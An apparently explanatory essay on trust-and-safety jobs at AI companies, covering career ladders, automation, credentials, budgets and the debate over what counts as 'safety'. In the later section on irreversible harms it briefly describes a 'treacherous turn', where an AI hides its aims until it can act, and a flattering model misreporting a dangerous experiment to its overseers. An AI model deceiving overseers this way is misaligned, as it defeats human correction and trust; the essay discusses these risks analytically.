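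At the AI companies, the specialist ladder for this work seems to be shorter. OpenAI describes its senior operations job as a "senior individual-contributor role". Anthropic's *Senior Safeguards Policy Lead, Cyber Harms* (2026) is the clearest example at that company. The person in this job decides who may use Anthropic's most sensitive cybersecurity capabilities and represents the company before regulators. The job requires no programming, and the listed duties don't include managing a team. Yet Anthropic offered the same salary range for it as for the enforcement analyst on elections and surveillance. Either the analyst's job is more senior than its title suggests, or "senior" and "lead" add less to the salary than an applicant might expect.

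The next step up is management. Anthropic's *Head of Policy Design, Societal Harms* manages the teams responsible for radicalization, child safety and user well-being, among other subjects. Even in a smaller department, its *Policy and Enforcement lead* had to run a team as well as do individual work. An expert on child exploitation who wants to keep working on cases may therefore reach the top of the ladder while a researcher with similar experience still has several levels above them. But the companies could have higher specialist levels that they fill only by promotion and never advertise.

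Another GitLab document, *People Technology and Analytics*, suggests why these levels are rare outside engineering. To justify a grade 8 specialist in personnel software, GitLab cited 223 people at this level across 112 companies and argued that it would struggle to attract and keep experts without such a post. An earlier version of GitLab's *Trust and Safety* shows that the staff trust-and-safety analyst was also grade 8 in January 2025. If an employer creates a senior specialist post only when it can point to others like it, a young field is at a disadvantage because few companies have the post yet. A lack of data makes this worse, and the field had no global pay survey until TSPA's in 2024.

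### Moving between ladders

The analyst could try to switch to a technical career, but GitLab's diagram shows no direct step from analyst to engineer. The two ladders join only when a senior member of either becomes a manager. People may still cross over, but they would be changing jobs and couldn't count on a normal promotion.

At an AI company, the most promising route is probably through evaluations, the tests of how a model behaves. An analyst might start by using SQL to find every conversation that resembles a troubling case. The analyst could then turn those cases into test questions, and later learn enough Python to run the test on each new model and compare the scores. At that point, the analyst is doing some of a safeguards engineer's work. Anthropic's safety evaluations job includes much of this work, and the company wants someone eager to use AI-assisted workflows such as Claude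 Code, its programming tool.

Tools that turn a description into a working script make the first steps easier for an analyst. The Python interview for a research job is a bigger obstacle, and writing a few useful scripts does not provide the experience Anthropic expects. The analyst would do best to design an experiment with a researcher and see it through to publication. Safeguards engineering is a more realistic goal, because knowing how people abuse a product is directly useful there.

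Technical staff can move between departments much more easily than other staff. Anthropic's *Privacy Research Engineer, Safeguards* was a research job inside the trust-and-safety department, and the Alignment Science team also studies defenses against misuse. A researcher who took the privacy job would join trust and safety but presumably keep a technical title and career ladder, which an enforcement analyst in the same department does not have. An employee's ladder therefore depends more on technical skill than on department.

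### Regional offices

Promotion can be harder for trust-and-safety staff who work far from headquarters. One of Shulruff and Menking's interviewees said that there were few senior leaders in India and the rest of the Asia-Pacific region, and that even people who worked late overlapped with colleagues in the United States for only three or four hours a day. She thought staff in the region had to work almost twice as hard for the same opportunities. The interviews took place in 2023 and 2024 and mostly concern online platforms.

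The same problem is likely at AI companies that need round-the-clock cover. OpenAI's analyst in Singapore works from Saturday to Wednesday. If the shift starts at 9 a.m., it is 5 or 6 p.m. the previous day in San Francisco. Colleagues there are finishing work on three of the five days and are off for the weekend on the other two. A manager in San Francisco could go months without seeing this analyst handle a difficult case, unless one of them regularly works outside normal hours.

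Moving to headquarters would help trust-and-safety staff, but may require a visa. Anthropic found operations roles hard to sponsor and did not explain why. One likely reason is that the H-1B, the main US visa for skilled workers, is meant for jobs that normally require a degree in a specific field, and trust and safety has no standard degree. Researchers have less need to move because research jobs are already concentrated near headquarters. Anthropic prefers its alignment researchers to live in the San Francisco Bay Area.

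### When software does the entry-level work

Many of today's senior trust-and-safety staff began in content moderation or customer support. Of the 47 people in Shulruff and Menking's study, 13 had been content moderators and seven had worked in customer support. Eighteen of the 47 were directors when interviewed. The sample can't be used to estimate how often moderators get promoted, because the study targeted people in middle and senior positions.

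Companies have been removing that step for years, first by outsourcing the work and now by automating many of the simpler decisions. A reviewer employed by a vendor is on the vendor's career ladder and must be hired as an outside candidate to move onto the AI company's. Only three of the 47 interviewees had worked for a vendor. GitLab's *Intermediate Software Security Engineer, Trust and Safety* describes a team that uses language models and behavioral detection to find abuse, and OpenAI wants its senior analysts to build AI-assisted tools themselves.

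Automating the simplest work may improve the job for people already employed. They see less disturbing material and spend more time on hard cases, checks of automated decisions and the design of the system. People trying to enter the field are worse off. OpenAI asks for five years' experience in Singapore and eight in San Francisco, which applicants must first get elsewhere. If AI companies and platforms all automate their simplest work and then recruit only experienced staff, they will compete for a shrinking group of candidates. Companies could replace the lost training with apprenticeships in which newcomers review a sample of automated decisions alongside an expert, but they would have to pay for work the software had already done.

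Automation could also take over some of the simpler tasks that newcomers to research learn from. One of the Alignment Science team's projects, for example, is to build a system that speeds up alignment research. Still, newcomers to research can use the same tools to run and publish more ambitious independent projects, while aspiring analysts can't use them to gain access to another company's abuse reports.

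### Standards without a qualification

A professional qualification could give trust-and-safety staff some of the proof that researchers get from papers, but the field has none that employers require. In June 2025, the International Organization for Standardization and its partner body for electrical technology published their first standard for trust and safety. *Information technology — The safe framework* (2025) recommends how organizations should manage risks from content and conduct on public digital products, and how to assess how well they do it. It applies to companies, so an analyst can't be certified under it. Experience applying the standard might help an analyst's résumé if regulators or large customers start asking for it.

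TSPA offers a curriculum, a job board, a library and career advice. It also runs TrustCon, a conference that drew more than 1,350 people from nearly 450 companies in 2026. If their employers allow it, analysts can speak there or publish in the field's journal, and so have public work to show.

Neighboring fields have gone further in formalizing credentials. Privacy professionals can earn certifications, and their professional association's survey, IAPP's *Salary and Jobs Report 2025-26*, helps them judge what these are worth. Yoo, Watkins and colleagues (2026) note in *Building and Governing AI Systems* that England's health service requires makers of health software to appoint a clinical safety officer, who must be a senior clinician with a current professional registration. The rule guarantees a post for someone with that credential and makes them accountable for the product's safety documents.

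A similar rule for chatbots would strengthen the position of trust-and-safety staff, but it would also have drawbacks. Shulruff and Menking's interviewees had studied subjects from social work to computer science, and many had entered the field by accident. A required qualification could shut out such people, including former moderators without degrees. It would also be hard to keep current, since new products bring new kinds of abuse. Safety researchers don't need a license because employers can read their work. For operations staff, a voluntary certificate based on realistic cases might be a reasonable substitute, if employers came to trust it.

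## Why is trust-and-safety work often treated as a cost center?

Many managers treat trust-and-safety work as an expense to keep down because a company knows exactly what the staff cost but can only estimate what they save. Some of the savings also go to users and the public and never appear in the company's accounts. Most of the research on this comes from social media and other online platforms. For AI companies, the main evidence is where OpenAI places its operations jobs.

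### What the label means

Companies judge a sales department on its revenue and a product division on its profit. They judge a cost center, such as payroll or building maintenance, on whether it does the required work within its budget, even if that work is essential and the budget is large. A sales manager who asks for another $1 million can promise $3 million in return, but the head of a cost center has to show that the required work can't be done without the money.

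*Evaluating the Forces Shaping the Trust & Safety Industry* (Eissfeldt and Mukherjee, 2023) describes trust-and-safety teams as "generally cost centers". Jan Eissfeldt ran trust and safety at the foundation behind Wikipedia, and Sujata Mukherjee headed Google's research on the subject. They add that these teams can slow a product's growth, for example by ruling out a feature or making it harder for advertisers to sign up. A finance department may therefore count lost sales, as well as the team's budget, as a cost of trust and safety.

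Some staff say this leads companies to value cheapness over quality. One trust-and-safety leader made that complaint in *Technology and Trust and Safety*, a 2024 report that Deloitte wrote for the UK's technology ministry, DSIT. Practitioners in Blackwell's workshops said, for example, that platforms often track how long each decision takes, which encourages moderators to cut corners. A reviewer who decides in 30 seconds costs a quarter as much per case as one who takes two minutes. The company sees the saving in the next month's figures, but it may not discover a wrong decision for a year, if ever.

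### Counting harm that did not happen

Suppose an AI company spends $9 million a year on 30 trust-and-safety staff, who close 50,000 fraudulent accounts. If each account would have cost the company $50 in stolen computing time and refunds, the team saved $2.5 million and looks like a bad investment. At $500 per account, it saved $25 million and looks like an excellent one. Nobody can observe what the closed accounts would have done, and some of the fraudsters probably opened new ones.

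The benefit of preventing rare disasters is even harder to measure. If the same team halves the yearly chance of a $1 billion disaster, from 2% to 1%, it saves the company an average of $10 million a year, which is more than the team costs. But the chance of getting through five years without a disaster is about 95% with the team and 90% without it, so the company can learn almost nothing from five quiet years. An executive who abolished the team would save $45 million over that time and would probably not see a disaster.

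Even a perfect estimate of the company's savings would leave out much of the benefit to users. If the team stops a scammer from stealing $2 million from users, and the company would not have refunded them, the company gains only if those users would have left or sued.

Estimating how much revenue a sales department generates also involves guesswork, since some customers would have bought the product without talking to a salesperson. Companies usually credit the department with the whole contract anyway. They have no similar convention for trust and safety, so its managers have to justify every dollar of benefit they claim.

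Trust-and-safety teams mostly report what they can count. One of Blackwell's participants noted that it is easier to report how many posts a company took down than how many problems it prevented. The number of takedowns is a poor measure of success because it rises both when detection improves and when abuse gets worse. Google and the Wikimedia Foundation survey users about how safe they feel, but Eissfeldt and Mukherjee point out that trust changes slowly and that users can't see preventive work.

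A company could get better evidence from an experiment, such as turning off a spam filter for a random 1% of users and comparing them with everyone else. But it couldn't ethically do this with protections against child abuse or suicide, so it lacks such evidence for some of its most important work.

Problems caused by moderation also tend to appear sooner than problems caused by a lack of it. A data scientist at Google told Blackwell that people notice a bad moderation decision at once, while an unmoderated community may seem fine for some time. The data scientist thought this made companies tend to moderate too little.

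### Why prevention earns so little credit

Management researchers Repenning and Sterman (2001) explained in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems That Never Happened* why companies neglect prevention even when it would save them money. They drew on more than a dozen case studies in industries such as cars, chemicals and semiconductors. The title comes from an engineer at a car company.

In their model, a team's output depends on the hours it works and on its capability, or how much it achieves per hour. Staff can raise output today by working longer. They can also spend time on improvements, such as maintenance or training, which raise capability but may take months or years to take effect. Capability declines if nobody maintains it.

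When output falls short of the target, managers usually press people to work harder. Once staff have no spare hours, they spend less time on improvement. Output rises at first because capability takes a while to decline, so the shortcut seems to work. Then capability falls, the shortfall returns, and managers apply more pressure, which leaves even less time for improvement. Repenning and Sterman call this the capability trap.

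Managers rarely notice the trap because the early results mislead them. In one of the paper's examples, managers want six more hours of productive work per person each week. Staff find two by cutting breaks and four by skipping training and improvement work. The managers see a six-hour gain, conclude that people had been slacking, and overestimate the effect of their pressure threefold.

A trust-and-safety team could easily fall into the same trap. Suppose its analysts spend four days a week clearing fraud reports and one day improving the automatic fraud detector. When reports surge, their manager puts them on the queue full time, and the backlog shrinks within weeks. Meanwhile, fraudsters learn to evade the aging detector, so more fraud gets through and more reports arrive. The decline may be faster than in a factory, because fraudsters deliberately work to defeat the detector, while factory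 machines only wear out.

The trap also affects careers, because someone who prevents a breakdown has no rescue to point to. Repenning and Sterman found that companies with frequent crises promote the people who rescue late projects and broken production lines, and they expected those people to favor others like themselves.

This part of the model fits trust and safety less well, because even staff who respond to emergencies may get little thanks. One of Shulruff and Menking's interviewees recalled how quickly the team removed footage of a livestreamed mass shooting and said it deserved applause instead of criticism. Few people outside a factory know when a production line stops, but the public sees a platform's failure first and may never hear how staff dealt with it.

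The industrial cases also show that prevention can save money. At Du Pont, a chemical company, plants that adopted planned maintenance cut their direct maintenance costs by an average of 20%, while costs rose by an average of 7% at 23 comparable plants that did not. The program might not explain the whole difference, because better-run plants may have joined sooner. At a BP refinery in Ohio that adopted a similar program, maintenance costs rose 30% in the first six months, before the benefits arrived. A department with a fixed annual budget might not survive such an increase.

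A team's success can also lead to cuts. A member of Du Pont's team predicted that the company would take people off the work as soon as the problems declined, and that the problems would then return. Company-wide cost-cutting later limited the program. A trust-and-safety team that reduces fraud to a low level faces the same risk, because a manager may conclude that the company no longer needs the team.

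### What trust-and-safety staff report

The most detailed recent evidence on how colleagues regard trust-and-safety staff comes from Shulruff and Menking's 47 interviews, held in 2023 and 2024 as part of a wider history of the field. The researchers found interviewees at in-person events and through referrals from other interviewees. Almost three-quarters had at least ten years' experience, and 35 lived in North America. Shulruff labeled passages in the transcripts and grouped them into themes, giving more weight to those that came up often.

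The interviewees often said others in their companies saw them as a cost center or, worse, as naysayers who blocked new products. The paper does not report how many of the 47 said this. One woman recalled that at first only the teams she worked with understood her job, so she had to explain herself carefully whenever she needed support from others. Another interviewee said the work often meant telling people no and "having everyone mad at you". Others described shortages of staff and tools, or said colleagues gave safety problems low priority.

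Delaying launches is a different problem from being a cost center. A cheap team that delays a launch by a month may annoy product managers more than an expensive one that never delays anything. To improve the team's standing, a company would therefore have to do more than increase its budget.

The study has several weaknesses as evidence about AI companies. People who attend the same events and refer one another may share the same grievances. The researchers asked about whole careers, so some complaints may concern an employer from a decade ago. The interviews ended before much of the recent change generative AI has brought to the field. Interviewees also said that understanding of their work was improving, largely because of press coverage. Both researchers have a background in the field and set out to argue that it deserves more recognition.

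Blackwell heard similar complaints in six workshops in June and July 2022. Her participants were platform staff, academics and people from charities, among others, and she began recruiting from industry with people she already knew. The industry participants described leaders who were reluctant to spend money on safety and preferred building new products to fixing existing ones. A former Facebook product manager said performance reviews there rewarded new features and large engineering projects, so people dropped the grueling work of dealing with outsourced moderation sites.

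But another participant, a former researcher at Facebook and Twitter, said that Facebook had spent billions on moderation and he couldn't tell whether the problem had improved. An executive who hears this from someone in the field has some reason to question the next budget request.

Deloitte interviewed 26 trust-and-safety leaders for the British report, and nearly all their teams found it hard to quantify the commercial return on their work. Some said that others in the company saw them as "friction". DSIT, the ministry that commissioned the research, warns that the sample is too small to represent the field. One of the ministry's aims was to help British firms sell safety technology, and a finding that teams lack resources and need better tools supports that aim.

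The three studies reach the same conclusion, but their respondents were mostly people who do this work or study it. People in many departments believe they deserve more money and respect. Interviews with finance chiefs and product managers would show whether they hold the opinions that trust-and-safety staff attribute to them.

### Budgets and reporting lines

Trust and safety can be a large expense. DSIT found that companies with more than 5,000 people in trust and safety, including outsourced workers, spent between $100 million and $5 billion a year on it. Most smaller companies spent $1 million to $5 million. One large platform had three times as many outsourced staff as employees. It wanted people who knew local languages and cultures, but another company leader described outsourcing as typical once the work becomes a commodity. A company would be expected to manage a cost center that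 way.

Spending also depends on events and on who runs the company. Eissfeldt and Mukherjee write that a single major incident can trigger heavy investment if it threatens the brand, while a company may refuse to pay for moderation that only one country or language needs. A vice president at a large platform told Deloitte that the first chief executive took an interest in trust and safety but the second did not.

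Most of Deloitte's interviewees worked in a department called trust and safety. Others worked under legal, compliance, finance, government affairs, information security or operations. The department matters because department heads pass their own targets on to their staff. A legal chief may worry most about lawsuits, and an operations chief about the cost of each case.

OpenAI seems to have changed which department these jobs belong to. In August 2025, it listed *Trust & Safety Operations Analyst* (2025) under Go To Market, the usual name for the part of a company that sells its products. It also put *Critical Harm Operations Analyst*, an undated listing, and the advertising operations job, posted in February 2026, under Go To Market. By June, OpenAI was listing the advertising job under Trust & Safety, and by September its senior operations job was there too.

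This apparent move out of the sales organization into a separate department may only reflect a difference in where the labels come from. The Go To Market listings appeared on venture capital firms' job boards, which may show a larger division than OpenAI's own site does. For example, OpenAI's site lists an August 2026 job, *Trust & Safety Ads Operations Analyst, Programs*, under "Trust & Safety", while a copy on an outside job board gives the team as "User Operations · Trust & Safety".

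Trust and safety is therefore probably a team within User Operations. This fits the Dublin posting, which placed the analysts in Support. The posting also listed Go To Market among the teams the analysts work with, which would be an odd way to describe their own division. Most likely, these jobs have left Go To Market but remain in customer support.

This might not improve their standing. A sales organization earns revenue, and its leaders may value an analyst who helps keep a large customer. Customer support, by contrast, is a classic cost center, and companies often judge it on how cheaply and quickly it closes tickets. OpenAI may judge its support staff differently, but it has not published their targets.

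### Why is safety research different?

Like trust-and-safety staff, safety researchers don't earn direct revenue. Under US accounting rules, companies generally record research as an immediate expense, as they do a trust-and-safety analyst's salary. The benefits of alignment research are also harder to measure than the benefits of stopping fraud, because much of it concerns future systems and harms that have never happened. If unmeasured benefits were enough to make a department a cost center, alignment research would fit that description better than trust and safety.

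Safety research differs in that it can improve the product. Safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. The method made chatbots much better at following instructions, so it was valuable even to executives who cared little about safety. A model that misleads users or ignores the limits they set is also a worse product. Research on distant risks does less to improve the product, and it may be more vulnerable to cuts when money is short.

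Trust-and-safety staff can also improve models, but others may get the credit. Suppose an analyst notices that a chatbot gives dangerous advice late in long conversations and collects 200 examples. A researcher turns them into a test, retrains the model and raises its score. The company can see that the researcher raised the score, but the analyst's contribution is easy to overlook.

Safety research probably helps with recruitment too. Many researchers want to work on safety, or at least for a company that takes it seriously, and those who join can often do other valuable research. If well-known safety researchers leave, the company may find it harder to hire their colleagues. Experienced trust-and-safety staff may also attract others in their field, but an AI company is less likely to compete hard for those recruits.

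Safety research also helps a company's reputation more than trust-and-safety work does. Research papers can show customers, governments and journalists that the company is working on a problem, even before it has a solution, while trust-and-safety work tends to attract outside attention when something has gone wrong. These explanations are plausible, but AI companies have not published the reasoning behind their budgets, so it is unclear how much each one matters.

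### When safety has a price

Some trust-and-safety work is now closely tied to revenue. OpenAI is building a team to "grow advertising in a way that is safe, trusted, and sustainable", according to the job posting. The team's analysts prepare for new kinds of ads and new markets, and improve support for advertisers. If a large brand agrees to advertise only after the company proves that it can keep out scams, the team can claim some of the credit for that contract.

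Advertising revenue can also give a company a reason not to enforce its rules. Banning a fraudulent advertiser who spends $1 million a year costs the company that revenue, while most of the losses the ban prevents would have fallen on users. Eissfeldt and Mukherjee write that a company funded by advertising has the strongest incentive to moderate when users and advertisers want the same standards. Both groups may object to violent images, but a dishonest advertiser wants looser rules than its victims do.

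Trust-and-safety work has a more direct link to revenue when it serves business customers. OpenAI's Dublin analysts work with customers and the company's account managers to settle difficult questions about safety, usage rules and compliance. When an analyst restores a wrongly blocked account before the customer cancels, the company knows how much revenue it has kept.

Lawsuits and regulation attach a financial cost to trust-and-safety failures. Britain's online safety law allows fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide revenue, and the EU's Digital Services Act allows up to 6%. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the British maximum would be $2 billion. A trust-and-safety manager can use that figure in a budget request, though the company still has to guess how likely the fine is.

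DSIT found that regulation was a main reason companies had made trust and safety a formal department. But a function can be required by law and still be a cost center, as payroll is. A company that only wants to comply may pay for no more than the legal minimum. Some of Deloitte's interviewees worried that colleagues saw their work as a response to regulation rather than as part of the company's purpose.

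Growth is a stronger argument, according to the report, because users who feel safe are more likely to stay. In its sample, 88% of companies said their investment in safety technology was rising. That figure is little evidence of the standing of staff, because a company that wanted to spend less on a cost center would also buy software.

Working close to revenue has not clearly raised pay. The midpoint of OpenAI's salary range for the advertising job was $234,500, almost the same as the $235,000 it had offered a general trust-and-safety analyst in August 2025. The top of the range was $280,000, the same salary OpenAI offered its critical harm analyst. Between February and June, the company raised the experience it wanted for the advertising job from five years to eight without changing the salary.

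## Why do some people say this work is not real safety?

Some people who fear that advanced AI could kill billions want to reserve the word "safety" for work to prevent that. By their standard, staff who ban scammers or handle conversations about suicide do useful work under a misleading name. Their published arguments are mostly about names and priorities, and there is little evidence that safety researchers look down on their trust-and-safety colleagues. Almost all the evidence comes from interviews, blog posts and academic papers, and hardly any from inside AI companies.

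### The view in its holders' words

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, announced a company called Safe Superintelligence in 2024. According to GZERO Media's *What is safe superintelligence*, he used "safe" to mean "safe like nuclear safety as opposed to safe as in 'trust and safety'".

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for more than a decade, told Albergotti (2024) something similar for *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*. He wanted one name for "having AIs not kill everyone" and another for making sure that banks' AI systems issue fair loans. His example was bias, but the same reasoning would apply to fraud or harassment.

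In *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe*, Soares counts an AGI (an AI about as generally capable as a person) as safe if deploying it carries at most a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. A chatbot that gave terrible advice to every suicidal user would meet this very low standard, though Soares thinks even that standard would be hard for an AGI to meet.

The meaning of "AI safety" has also changed. In *Alignment and safety part one*, Krueger (2026) recalls that people worried about human extinction adopted the term around 2015 and deliberately included problems such as self-driving car crashes to make their concern seem more respectable. Some later promoted the term "existential safety" because "AI safety" no longer referred specifically to that concern. Krueger, a former research director at the UK's AI Security Institute, belongs to this community.

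### Higher stakes

If a research program lowered the chance that AI kills all eight billion people by a tenth of a percentage point, it would save eight million lives on average. A very successful crisis team might save 800 people a year. Someone who cares deeply about those 800 could still conclude that the research matters ten thousand times as much, and that calling both "safety" hides the difference.

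Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, holds a milder version of this view. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) quotes him as saying that machines replacing humans as the most intelligent beings would be a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. Hinton added that those problems need urgent attention.

But present harms include deaths too. *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash* (Vykhrest, 2025) points to lawsuits by parents whose teenagers died by suicide after using chatbots. The comparison also depends heavily on that tenth of a percentage point, which nobody can measure. If the research lowers the risk by only one in a hundred million, it saves 80 lives on average, and the crisis team saves more. People who favor the research therefore need evidence that it works, as well as evidence that the disaster would be enormous.

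Enforcement staff also deal with some of the gravest risks. At Anthropic, for example, some work on cyberattacks and others look for violent extremists. If a terrorist wants a chatbot's help with a biological weapon, the company might first notice a suspicious account. An analyst who recognizes the plan does more to prevent a catastrophe than a researcher who makes a model slightly more polite. High stakes are a reason to rank some harms above others, but each department works on both large and small harms.

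### Harms that nobody can correct later

A company can change a bad rule the next day, but it may not get a second attempt if an AI system escapes human control. Sutskever compared the problem to building a nuclear reactor that must not melt down even in an earthquake, according to *Ilya Sutskever's thoughts on AI safety (July 2023)*. In *AI alignment topics*, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop the training method based on human feedback, likewise set aside funding for research on "irreversible unintended effects on society's trajectory" and excluded short-term problems.

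Häggström describes a scenario called the treacherous turn, in which an AI hides its real aims until it is strong enough to act on them. A company could watch such an AI behave well for years and learn nothing about what it would do with more power. In that case, the usual trust-and-safety method of releasing a product, watching for abuse and improving the defenses would fail.

A user's death is irreversible, even if the company later corrects its model. This only partly answers the objection, because the company can still protect other users, whereas humanity might not get another chance if it loses control of AI.

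A better reply is that the same fault in training can cause both everyday and severe failures. Suppose a company trains a model on people's approval, and the model becomes too eager to please. Today it agrees with a user who says life is hopeless. A more capable version might tell the engineers who check its work that a dangerous experiment is going well, because that is what they want to hear. Someone who studies the first failure may learn how to prevent the second. Casper likewise rejects a divide between existential and near-term safety work in *Existential AI safety is not separate from near term*.

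Trust-and-safety work overlaps only partly with alignment research. An alignment researcher could learn a lot from a case in which a model drops its instructions late in a long conversation, but probably nothing about loss of control from one in which someone pays for an account with a stolen credit card.

### What companies would do anyway

A company whose chatbot insults customers loses business, so it will pay someone to stop the insults. It has much less reason to pay for protection against a disaster that would harm everyone, including people who never bought its product. On this argument, a donor or a talented graduate who wants to do good should leave embarrassing outputs for companies to fix and work on the risk they neglect.

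This reasoning comes naturally to followers of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good and has strongly influenced research on catastrophic risk. They usually consider both how serious a problem is and how neglected it is.

Companies also have commercial reasons to release products, and these are often stronger. Suppose a new feature will bring in $50 million in its first month, and the company expects safety problems to cost it $5 million in refunds and bad publicity. It will probably release the feature even if users suffer $100 million in harm. Roytburg and Miller (2025) argue in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* that profits depend more directly on what a model can do than on restraint. TSPA's *The Purpose and Role of T&S Teams* warns that protecting users can conflict with growth and marketing.

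Fear of embarrassment doesn't always prevent bad decisions. Vykhrest cites a leaked Meta policy that allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. The policy badly embarrassed Meta when it became public, but that risk hadn't stopped the company from adopting it.

The argument would also disqualify safety research that improves the product, such as training on human feedback. Whether a problem is neglected helps a donor decide where to spend the next dollar, but it doesn't determine what counts as safety. Airlines have strong commercial reasons to avoid crashes, yet people still call aircraft maintenance safety work.

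### Credit for the easier problem

An AI company could announce that it has doubled its safety staff to 400 when 390 of them work on spam, fraud and abusive messages. A legislator who reads the announcement may think the company is well prepared for dangerous future systems, though only ten people work on them. The announcement would be true, but using "safety" for both kinds of work would make the hardest problem look less neglected than it is.

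In the passage Casper quotes, Christiano raised a related fear that companies would use alignment methods to make "extremely conservative and inoffensive systems". People who found those systems annoying might then turn against alignment itself. But he also thought some near-term uses of alignment could be top priorities in their own right.

Others feared that a broad definition would make safety a partisan issue. One person who attended a White House advisory committee meeting told Albergotti that it combined political subjects, such as content moderation, with less divisive ones, such as preventing biological weapons. Krueger thinks something like this has since happened. He writes that the Trump administration and technology interests have used safety's association with "wokeness" to dismiss widely held concerns, including about extinction, although he isn't sure how well this has worked.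 Some organizations now say "AI security" instead of "AI safety".

Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, disputes the history behind the complaint. She told Albergotti that academics first defined the problem of safe algorithms and that trust-and-safety teams at technology companies built on their work. In her view, the broad meaning of "safety" came first, and the UK government tried to narrow it in 2023.

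In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) ask which definition of the term would be most useful. They propose that research belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They think many researchers would accept this definition if asked, but in practice treat work on bias, privacy or misinformation as marginal. Where the boundary is drawn influences who gets funding and whom governments consult as experts. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would judge each project on its merits, so research on extinction could still receive most of the money if it had the best case.

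Their definition covers research, and most enforcement work isn't research. But if studying how to stop a chatbot from encouraging suicide counts as safety, it would be odd to exclude the work of stopping it.

A company that uses a broad definition can also be precise about what its staff do. The company in the example could report that 390 people work on abuse and ten on loss of control. A narrow definition would let a company take misleading credit in a different way, by publishing impressive alignment papers while cutting the staff who protect its users. Roytburg and Miller note that critics already accuse some alignment researchers of "safetywashing" for treating good scores on technical tests as proof that a model has good values.

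### "A ghost story"

Many critics say that work on future catastrophes is speculation and distracts from the people AI is harming now. Häggström quotes Meredith Whittaker, a prominent critic of the technology industry, calling existential risk from AI "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story".

The criticism has merit. Nobody has observed a superintelligent machine, so researchers have to argue from theory or experiment on weaker systems. If a predicted disaster doesn't happen, the people who expected it can say it will happen later. Meanwhile, people who lose a job or a loan because of a biased system must wait for help until experts have solved a problem that may never arise.

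Häggström replies that the danger follows from fairly modest assumptions: people can build machines far more capable than themselves, they may do so soon, and such machines could pursue the wrong goals unless someone prevents it. He admits that this isn't a mathematical proof. In 2024 he could point to only isolated examples of deception by GPT-4. Systems have become much more capable since then, which makes it harder to dismiss the subject as science fiction but doesn't establish how likely a catastrophe is.

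It is also uncertain whether attention to distant risks draws attention or resources away from present ones. Häggström cites an early study that found a substantial rise in attention and resources for AI ethics in 2023, after extinction warnings filled the news. He also cites an experiment in which people who first read about such risks gave more support to dealing with present harms. The 2023 rise might have other causes, since ChatGPT had made every question about AI more prominent. Neither study measured how a company divides a fixed budget, where an extra $1 million for researchers could well mean $1 million less for enforcement.

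### How far apart are the two research fields?

Academic researchers on AI safety and AI ethics rarely write papers together, according to the largest study of the question, which Roytburg and Miller released in December 2025. They began with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They searched these for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then had a language model remove irrelevant results. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

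A paper that matched only safety terms counted as pure safety, and one that matched only ethics terms counted as pure ethics. The two groups were almost the same size, at 45% and 46% of the total, and only 9.5% of the papers were mixed. Roytburg and Miller then labeled the authors the same way and mapped who had written papers together, leaving out anyone with only one paper.

In a study of co-authorship between safety and ethics researchers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. If people had chosen co-authors without regard to field, the figure would have been about half. Chains of shared co-authors connected 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs within five steps, compared with 21.5% when the researchers shuffled the field labels at random.

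The gap is probably real, but 83.1% may exaggerate it. Authors get their labels from their papers, so writing a safety paper together moves both co-authors toward the safety label. This makes them look alike even if they chose each other for other reasons. The figure is also little help in understanding people who work in both fields. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% were mixed, yet the published percentages only add up if every collaborator counts as either safety or ethics. Roytburg and Miller must have left the mixed authors out or assigned each to a side.

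Another of their findings is weaker than it sounds. They write that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields, but their table counts authors, not papers. The top 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest routes between safety and ethics researchers. With the field labels shuffled, the figure is still 86.4%, because a few prolific people connect almost everyone in a network like this, whatever their subjects.

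Academic ethics is an imperfect stand-in for trust and safety. Ethics researchers mostly study fairness, accountability and transparency, often as outside critics of technology companies. Trust-and-safety staff work for those companies and spend much of their time on fraud, child abuse and threats. They seldom publish, so an analyst who supplied every case in a safety researcher's experiment might never appear in a co-author network. Some of the problems they work on may even count as safety rather than ethics, because academics who study how to prevent misuse of models often call their work safety or security.

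Companies sometimes combine the fields anyway. Albergotti reported that Google had moved 90% of its Responsible Innovation Team, an ethics group, into its trust-and-safety team.

### Whom do trust-and-safety staff protect?

If trust-and-safety staff mainly protect their employers, that would support the claim that they don't do real safety work. For an article on trust and safety at online platforms, Denyer Willis (2023) conducted 64 interviews and observed a group of practitioners from several companies. According to Shulruff and Menking's summary, he found that the practitioners were oriented mainly toward protecting their companies.

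His explanation draws on the sociologist Max Weber, who described the city as both a market and a fortress. Merchants need protection from thieves and cheats before they will trade. No single authority provides it across the internet, so companies have built their own. Trust-and-safety staff decide who may enter these online markets and what may happen there, which lets strangers trust each other enough to do business. This work does protect the people who trade, but companies pay for it because the trade is profitable.

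By contrast, the 47 people Shulruff and Menking later interviewed cited a wish to protect users and make the world safer far more often than any other reason for doing the work.

Both findings could be right, because a person's motive can differ from the employer's reason for paying them. One of the 47 had thought he was helping society progress, then realized this lasted only "as long as it benefited the business". Staff may also lack the power to act on their intentions. *Trust and Safety: What's in a name?*, another interview study, found that staff don't have the visibility, resources or authority to do their job properly.

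Interviews are a weak way to settle whether these staff protect users or the company, since few people say they work to protect a corporation. It would be better to look at cases in which the two interests conflict, such as when a fraudulent advertiser is profitable, and see what the investigator recommends and what the company does. We would learn much more about both the staff and their employers from a hundred such cases.

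The same doubt applies to safety researchers. Someone may join an AI company to protect humanity and spend three years making its product more reliable. If that work counts as safety because it also protects people, then a trust-and-safety investigator's work counts for the same reason.

### Abstract problems and messy cases

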